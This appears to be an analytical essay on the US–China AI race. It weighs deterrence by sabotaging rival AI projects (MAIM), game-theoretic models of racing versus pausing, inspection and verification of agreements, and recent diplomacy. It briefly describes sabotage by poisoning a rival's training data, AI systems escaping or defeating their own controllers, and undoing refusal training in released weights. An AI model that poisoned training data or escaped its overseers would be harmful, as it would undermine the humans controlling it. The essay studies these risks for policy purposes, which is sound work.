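Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of attack could make the AI race safer. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, when their paper came out. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, a name that echoes mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and knowing this would deter every state from trying.

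Their proposal has several levels of attack:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the project, for example by tampering with training data so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centres' cooling systems or the power stations that supply them.
4. Armed forces bomb the data centres, though the three consider this probably unnecessary.
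5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments explain the levels of escalation to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a general war. It also recommends building data centres far from cities to reduce the number of people an attack might kill.

One precedent cited for sabotaging a leading AI project is the American debate in the early 1960s about attacking China's nuclear programme. President Kennedy's government sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action. The case gives little support for confidence in sabotage, because the United States decided not to attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

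An important weakness of deterrence by sabotage is that a country whose bid for superintelligence fails might lose only some data centres, whereas a country that launches a nuclear attack can expect to lose its own cities. Suppose making a bid takes 1 point from the leader and success adds 10. The leader will try if it has more than a 10 percent chance of succeeding. To deter it, the follower needs at least a 90 percent chance of both noticing the project and stopping it, which means about 95 percent for each. If each chance were 80 percent, the bid would succeed 36 percent of the time and would be well worth making.

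The follower might get several attempts, since training a model takes months. Three independent attempts, each with a 64 percent chance of success, would stop the project about 95 percent of the time. But the attempts probably wouldn't be independent, because the leader would repair whatever weakness the first one used.

### When to attack

A state that plans to sabotage bids for dominance has to decide what counts as one. American companies train stronger models every few months, mostly as ordinary business. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI research that runs without people, but companies are approaching that gradually. China would have to decide whether to attack when AI led 50 percent of a company's research, 90 percent or some other share, and it couldn't measure that share from outside.

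*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, is a paper from MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence. It compares the proposal with one that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made in 2023. Yudkowsky wanted an international ban on frontier AI development, with members ready to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Both plans assume that states can see dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. If progress could go from unremarkable to unstoppable within weeks, states would have to attack much earlier. The danger would then be less obvious and the attack harder to justify, although a ban would at least give states an agreed threshold for acting.

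A vague threat can still deter. The United States has long refused to say exactly what it would do if China attacked Taiwan, partly in the hope that uncertainty will make Beijing cautious. But a vague threat works less well when the forbidden activity looks like normal business, because the leader can engage in it without meaning to.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. AI projects are easier to hide than missile launches, though training a frontier model currently takes so many chips and so much electricity that rivals would probably notice the buildings. If algorithms keep improving at the rate described earlier, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in two years, which would make it easier to hide. A leader that feared sabotage would also have more reason to spread its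 chips among many sites or put them underground.

### What an attack would achieve

Destroying a data centre would deprive the leader of chips and time, but the model would survive because the developer can keep copies of its weights elsewhere. If the leader needs another 12 months to reach some decisive capability and an attack removes 30 percent of its compute, it will need about 17 months instead, assuming that progress is proportional to compute. That five-month delay is shorter than the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones on average, so the leader could still get there first.

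Attacks on nuclear programmes have also had mixed results. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme. Around 2009 a computer worm called Stuxnet, usually attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran replaced them and went on enriching. Delay can still be useful if something else stops the programme in the meantime. The Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's programme before it produced a bomb.

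Sabotage could be more effective against AI if it happened repeatedly and the leader couldn't tell what was wrong with its models. But a saboteur who damaged the parts of a model that keep it under control might cause the disaster the attack was supposed to prevent.

### Escalation between nuclear powers

Critics at RAND worry most about a wider war. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that threatening to sabotage another country's AI is unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this objection mistakes self-defence for aggression, because a state that pursues dominance through superintelligence is already threatening everyone else.

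The reply may be right about the ethics, but it doesn't make retaliation less likely. If China bombed a data centre in Texas, few Americans would agree that the company inside it had started the war. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, so governments are willing to target these buildings. But neither the UAE nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, so an attack on American or Chinese soil would be far more dangerous.

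Covert cyberattacks are less likely to start a war. Stuxnet didn't start one, and the victim of a secret attack can choose to keep quiet about it. But a government can't be deterred by an attack it doesn't know about. To threaten the leader, the follower has to reveal some of what it can do, which helps the leader defend against it.

It is also unclear whether governments take superintelligence seriously enough to attack over it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the MAIM argument into three claims, the first about what China would expect to happen to its power if the United States built superintelligence first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that spies and military hackers don't need much persuading, since their job already includes watching rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it. They also think Chinese analysts are as alert to the importance of AI as American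 ones. This explains why intelligence agencies and militaries would prepare for an attack, but a president or party leader would have to order a serious one.

In another RAND study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash look at the factors that might lead to such an order. According to the newsletter Import AI's summary, they conclude that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. That creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because leaders who don't believe in superintelligence won't prepare for it, while leaders who do may decide they can't let a rival have it. MAIM depends on the same belief. If the belief is too weak, the threat of sabotage isn't credible, and if it is very strong, the conflict may escalate beyond sabotage.

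The threat of attack or sabotage could also make the leader hurry. The Lowy Institute essay on the "suicide region" argues that if moving first brings a large enough advantage, a state has a reason to launch an unfinished, unsafe system before its rival can deploy one. A leader that expected sabotage soon would have another reason to do this.

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states would sabotage the leader and that this would produce stability. The first prediction is better supported, because states already spy on and hack one another and would have much more reason to do so if they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. It is much less clear whether sabotage would stop the leader or only make the race more secretive.

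In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, proposes reducing the fear through mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller also want the United States to develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI weapons. In the six-period example, measures like these raise *q*. A follower that expected its chance of winning to fall only to 55 percent would get more from peace than from war, as long as the leader gave it enough in the first period.

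Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by limiting its own new strength or handing some of it over, because this can save it from attack. European powers once did something similar by letting rivals take territory to balance their own gains. A leader in AI could share access to its models or chips, though its smaller lead would then protect it less if its rival cheated.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely place for a war between the United States and China, and the dispute over it predates the AI race. Beijing has claimed the island since 1949 and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but hasn't promised to defend it. Because American AI developers depend on Taiwan's chip factories, a conflict over the island would become part of the AI race whatever started it.

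China probably couldn't capture Taiwan's chip industry in working order. The factories depend on foreign suppliers, which would stop deliveries. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced machines remotely if China invaded. China could still deny the factories to everyone else, possibly without invading. Taiwan imports more than 95 percent of its energy, so a blockade could shut the factories down.

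A halt in Taiwan's chip exports would hurt the United States more than China in the AI race, because American export controls already keep China from buying most of the best chips. Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute and expects to have 30 in a year, mostly from Taiwanese chips, while the follower has 1 unit and expects to have 2, using chips from its own factories. If Taiwan's exports stopped and the leader got no new chips, its advantage in a year would be 5 to 1 instead of 15 to 1. The real effect would be smaller, since the leader has some other suppliers and China still depends on foreign parts, but the leader's advantage would still shrink.

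Some Taiwanese and American commentators have called Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield", because China would harm itself by attacking it. Export controls weaken this protection, since a country that can't buy the chips loses less if they disappear. The controls may still be worth having, but their supporters should take this drawback into account.

Hendrycks and colleagues favour making AI chips in the United States, so that an attack on Taiwan couldn't cripple American AI. Once enough American factories exist, China will have less to gain from cutting off the island's exports. Until then, a Chinese government that wanted to slow American AI this way would have a reason to act before the opportunity disappeared, which is the commitment problem again. Less dependence on Taiwan might also make the United States less willing to fight for it.

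China's decision whether to attack Taiwan would probably depend more on its own military strength, Taiwanese politics and its reading of American resolve than on anyone's progress towards superintelligence. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war there would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of world output, and China would suffer some of the worst losses. An invasion across more than 100 kilometres of sea could also fail, which would be a disaster for the Communist Party. AI could still be the deciding factor if Chinese leaders came to believe that the American lead was about to become permanent.

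## When self-interested states would agree to slow down

A state that is losing the AI race could attack the leader, but it could also offer to slow down if the leader does the same. Whether both would agree depends on what each expects to gain by waiting. Fear of a catastrophe makes states pause in some researchers' models but does not slow them in others.

### Why fear of disaster might not stop a race

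Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works out the mathematics of the "suicide region" mentioned earlier, in which states deploy unsafe AI for fear of coming second. In his model, either of two states could deploy AGI. A safe system is worth *V*, the chance that it is safe is *π*, and a disaster costs each state *D*. Deploying costs *I*, and the state that comes second gets a share *S* of the system's value. The payoffs are

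first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D

Suppose that V = 10, π = 0.8, D = 100 and I = 1, and that the state in second place gets no benefit. Coming first has an expected payoff of 8 − 20 − 1 = −13, and coming second has an expected payoff of −20. A state would therefore rather deploy than let its rival do so, even though it expects to end up worse off than if AGI didn't exist. The possible disaster lowers its expected payoff by 20 either way, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice.

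With these numbers, a state wants to be first whenever *V* is above 1.25, but the benefits of deployment outweigh its downsides only when *V* is above 26.25. The suicide region lies between those two values. If a disaster were ten times as bad, the upper limit would rise to about 251 and the lower one would not change.

This result depends on the disaster striking both states. If it struck only the state that deployed, coming second would be worth 0 instead of −20, and neither state would deploy until *V* reached 26.25.

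Fear can even speed up the race if each state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent. Coming second is then worth −30 to that state. Deploying first would be worth −21 even if AGI had no value, so the state would rather deploy first.

However, these payoffs cover only coming first or second. If both states could hold back permanently, each would get 0, which is better than −13, and the game would be a stag hunt. Tan replies that once a race is under way, a state has to expect its rival to continue. He contrasts his result with a RAND model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues, in which states choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can last if misaligned AI would harm the states more than being first would benefit them. Tan's model therefore describes states that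 can't trust a halt to last, but it doesn't prove that such trust is impossible.

### How the same fear could support a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, each of two states either races for superintelligence, with a 15 percent chance of losing control of what it builds, or pauses to make development safe, which removes the risk. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* = 1, the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*.

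The leader is ahead by Δ. If both states make the same choice, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where a small σ means a sharp contest. A state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 in relative capability.

Suppose two equal states have W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2. If both pause, each gets 0.5 on average. A state that races alone has an 82 percent chance of winning, but the risk of catastrophe lowers its payoff to 0.45. If both race, each gets about 0.13, and a state that pauses while its rival races gets −0.06. Each state therefore does best by making the same choice as its rival.

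The table shows how large *C* must be before a state pauses, when the two are equally capable:

| | If the rival also pauses | Even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, sharp contest (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Winner takes everything, blunter contest (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.81 | 5.91 |

When W = 1, losing safely is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C. For a government that thinks defeat by its rival would be as bad as human extinction, C is zero, so it will always race against an equal rival. The first figure in the table means that extinction has to be worse than defeat by about 1.6 times the difference between winning and losing. Many people would say it is much worse than that, but a government preoccupied with its own survival might not.

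### What separates the two models

In both models a catastrophe hurts everyone, and both can include a winner-take-all contest. But in the moratorium model, two states remove the danger by pausing, while in Tan's, a state that waits only leaves its rival to take the same risk. Which model is more realistic depends on whether each state can see that the other has stopped.

The winner's advantage matters in both. In the table, reducing it from 1 to 0.7 halves the level of fear that mutual restraint requires. In Tan's example, the state in second place would have to receive about 49 percent of the value before competition stopped causing deployment earlier than is best for the two states together. He also suggests requiring a state or company to post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys a system without a safety certificate, but no authority could impose this on rival states.

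The moratorium model rests on optimistic assumptions about what follows a pause. One state still wins, but more safely, and research during the pause always makes the system controllable. If a long pause left the problem unsolved, both governments would have to keep choosing restraint indefinitely.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite polls, warnings by scientists, the declaration 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the government AI safety institutes that followed. But this trend has partly reversed. Mr Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025, and both the British and American institutes later dropped the word "safety" from their names. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban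 on superintelligence. Their affiliation doesn't affect the mathematics, but it is a reason to check the paper's account of the politics.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman start from what advocates of racing already believe, instead of estimating the dangers. These advocates assume, first, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and, second, that governments know this, act rationally and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should expect a state to face three dangers in turn.

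The first danger is war. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it. They might not attack if they didn't understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no need to race them. Hiding a project of that scale would be very hard. Rivals might also hold off because they expected to win, but that would require a close race, which would leave no time for safety. If they could steal the research, the American lead would disappear, and failing to steal it would give them more reason to attack.

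The second danger is loss of control. A country would probably need very fast improvement in AI to gain a decisive advantage, because slower improvement would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. But methods of control are most likely to fail when AI improves quickly, and a system that could defeat every rival army could also defeat its own country's.

The third risk arises even if the system obeys. Whoever controlled it, perhaps a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over everyone else in the country, so a race that the American government entered to protect democracy could destroy democracy in the United States.

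Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should prefer mutual restraint and would need little trust to choose it. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone is worth 2, a mutual race is worth 1 to each, and holding back alone is worth 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same.

In another example from the same paper, holding back requires much more trust. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 percent sure that China would too.

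That calculation leaves out war and the threat to democracy. If each added an independent 10 percent chance of disaster, building would carry a total risk of about 27 percent, and holding back would be better. The trap therefore exists only if the dangers of racing are large compared with the danger of trusting the rival, and nobody has measured either.

### If a decisive advantage is only probable

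Few governments are certain that superintelligence would be decisive, and doubt weakens the trap. Suppose that being first brings ordinary benefits, such as stronger industry, worth 1 point. A decisive advantage would add 4 points, but the dangers that come with it would cost 10. If a state has a chance *p* of gaining that advantage, racing against a rival that holds back is worth

1 + 4p − 10p = 1 − 6p

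If the advantage is certain, the state loses 5 points by racing. But if the probability of that advantage, *p*, is below one-sixth, the state gains by racing. A government that puts the probability at 10 percent will pursue the ordinary benefits and accept what looks like a small risk.

The trap is therefore a good argument against a deliberate race for superintelligence, but a much weaker one against the race for better AI already under way. It is also weak when governments disagree about the risk. If one puts the risk at 10 percent and the other at 50 percent, the first will race, and the second will have to respond even though it would have preferred a halt.

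Some dangers don't require a decisive advantage. An AI system too weak to defeat a superpower could still escape and do enormous damage, and a rival could attack because it wrongly believed a project would be decisive. If the harm from these dangers outweighs the 1 point of ordinary benefits, racing is a mistake in the example whatever *p* is.

### Why cheating gets easier during a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) points out that if both states agreed to stop, they would probably go on building data centres for ordinary uses. A state that broke the agreement after two years would then have far more compute for a secret project than it had on the first day, and would need less time to overtake its rival.

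In his main example, the follower starts six months behind. If it raced in secret from the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than the original lag because the follower used to make most of its progress by copying the leader, and a leader that has stopped produces little new to copy. After two years, when compute has doubled four times, catching up takes less than six months.

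Each country gets 2.5 points if both keep the agreement and 1 point if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and its victim gets 0.6. Without inspections, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With inspections, a country that discovers cheating in time can resume racing, which leaves the cheat with 1 point.

Inspections therefore have to be good enough to deter cheating, but not so expensive that either country would prefer to race:

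| Months into the pause | Time a secret project needs to catch up | Average time in which inspectors must find it | Value of the agreement after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile in month 18.9, when its value falls below the 1 point each country would get by racing. Neither side's models have improved by then, so a government that watched only the gap between the two sides' models would miss this change.

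At the start of this example, inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of discovering a secret project in time to make cheating worth no more than complying. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that feared for its survival would be unlikely to accept those odds. It would demand more inspections, which would make the agreement fail sooner.

How long the agreement can last depends heavily on the inputs. If inspections cost half as much, it can last until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it can't begin. If both countries also do equally good safety research, and verify this, it lasts until month 25.5. But a follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and an agreement with that follower would fail from the start unless inspections became cheaper.

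Gan's payoffs are illustrative. He also counts cheating as successful once the rival passes the level at which the leader froze, even though in his simulation the leader restarts and still reaches the final stage first. When he uses the higher risks from the simulation, the agreement works only between about month 6 and month 10. Any earlier, a leader that caught its rival cheating would find it too dangerous to resume racing, so its threat to resume wouldn't deter the rival.

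Gan's results are a serious problem for Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. Under that plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 at the level of the best human experts, and restart 60 months later, in 2040. In Gan's model, the clock would stop if neither country added any compute, but that freeze would also limit ordinary business. Better algorithms discovered outside the frozen projects would still speed up a secret project.

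### What inspectors would have to find

Arms control works best when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology isn't spread throughout the economy. AI in general meets both conditions poorly. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would meet them better, as long as it needs data centres too large to hide.

Plan A shows what an inspection system might include. Each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Developers could do training runs only in audited centres.

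The hardest part would be proving that a country has no hidden AI systems. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that its rival would have to rule out secret data centres as well as check the systems it knew about, which might require tracking large amounts of compute throughout the country's territory. Checking a known system once wouldn't be enough either, because anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

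Inspectors would have to count chips very accurately. In Gan's model, the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, so a country that hid a quarter of its research chips could work in secret at half its normal speed. Hiding just 4 percent would allow a fifth of normal speed, which might still be enough for a useful project.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring good enough to catch cheating often exposes military secrets too. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the chips that run military AI away from the sites where developers train frontier models, so that inspectors could visit the training sites without seeing the military chips.

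An agreement could also limit the compute used to train any one model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that this would slow progress without stopping it, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. They could train a stronger model each year with the same compute, and governments would have to decide whether to lower the limit.

### How an agreement would end

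Governments are more likely to sign an agreement if they know how they could leave it. Finke looked at treaties on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none set out what would end the whole treaty. Most only include rules for how a single country can withdraw. The United States, for example, left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

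He considers a council of experts that would decide when AI had become safe enough, but governments might disagree with the council or resent the loss of control. Companies would also have a lot of money riding on its decision. He recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it.

Countries could still withdraw in an emergency, with four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that the others would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to build one. The rule would help honest governments that had changed their minds, but it would do nothing about secret projects, because a determined cheat would have no reason to give notice.

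### How a leader could promise restraint

A leader could also try to reassure its rivals without slowing down, by showing that it wouldn't use superior AI to destroy or subjugate them. Patell and Guest call this strategy "restraint." It is meant to solve the commitment problem that can lead a weakening state to attack.

A state that leads in AI can't easily prove its good intentions by spending money. Suppose that avoiding an attack on its AI projects is worth 3 points to a peaceful leader, and 10 to an aggressive one that plans to dominate everyone later. The aggressive leader would pay more than the peaceful one to reassure its rivals, so a willingness to pay doesn't show that a leader is peaceful.

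A promise not to attack is more convincing if the state making it would lose something by breaking it. The leader could keep many of its chips in another country and use them over the internet, on the understanding that the host would destroy them if the leader attacked anyone. If domination is worth 10 points to the leader and peace is worth 6, the chips have to be worth more than 4 to deter an attack. But a state with a decisive advantage might find that loss trivial or take the chips back by force.

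Domestic measures could help a little. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, including a covert one, and developers could train models to respect the sovereignty of other states. But a later Congress could repeal the requirement, and someone could retrain the models. A rival also has to consider how a future president would behave with power no earlier president had.

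Patell and Guest admit that it would be very hard to reassure a rival that was certain the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. Real governments are less certain. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, the same chance that the United States would get it first, and the same chance that it would then use it against China. The overall risk is 12.5 percent. If American promises reduced the last figure to 20 percent, the overall risk would fall to 5 percent. That might be enough to keep China from attacking, even though it still wouldn't trust the United States much.

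### The diplomatic record

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

In September 2026, after Mr Trump met Mr Xi, the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

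The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They reportedly reached an understanding about AI in military decisions, but Mr Trump rejected global regulation of AI.

These steps could reduce the risk of a war that neither side wants. If a Chinese AI agent accidentally broke into an American power company, for example, officials could use the incident channel to explain. But the channel and the meetings don't limit what either country may build or let either one count the other's chips. In the models' terms, they might increase trust a little without changing the payoffs.

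Mr Trump's position doesn't strictly rule out an agreement with China alone, since a deal between two countries isn't global regulation. But a verified pause would require Chinese or international inspectors to visit American data centres, which would be far more intrusive than anything the two governments have announced.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries eventually cooperate too. His company committed to the first step without waiting for the others. He also wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible, so that they can slow down without falling behind.

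China could object that an agreement preserving America's lead asks it to stop while it is behind. Mr Xi's statement that AI shouldn't be "a solo performance by a single country" is hard to reconcile with such an agreement. Export controls are also one of the main ways to maintain the lead, and *Beijing Review* has published the argument that American restrictions help drive the race.

The moratorium model gives some support to this objection. In the model, a large lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. In the earlier example, two equal states would both pause if each trusted the other. If one state instead has an advantage of 0.2, its chance of winning when both pause rises to 88 percent, and it will pause even if the follower races. But the follower will race, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent and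 its payoff from 0.12 to 0.21, even after allowing for the risk of catastrophe.

Sharing the benefits could change this. The follower in this example would pause too if losing safely were worth a little more than a third as much as winning, instead of nothing. So Mr Amodei's older idea that democracies should share AI's benefits with countries that support them might matter more to an agreement than the size of the American lead, if the offer included China.

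A lead gives the United States more time to respond to cheating. Gan estimates that the follower would need 2.9 more months to catch up if it copied the leader half as fast, and 1.3 more months if its research capacity grew half as fast. Better security at American AI companies might therefore give the United States more time than tighter chip controls would. It would also give Beijing less to complain about, since a company that protects its own secrets isn't taking anything away from China.

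If the United States agrees to slow down and China doesn't, the benefit depends on whether the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's project. If it does, a race at full speed ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time in Gan's simulation. The risk falls to 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months to do safety research. But if the follower continues its project after the leader finishes, the same pause reduces the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. An American slowdown without China would then achieve very little unless the United States could later stop the Chinese project or persuade China to make it safe.
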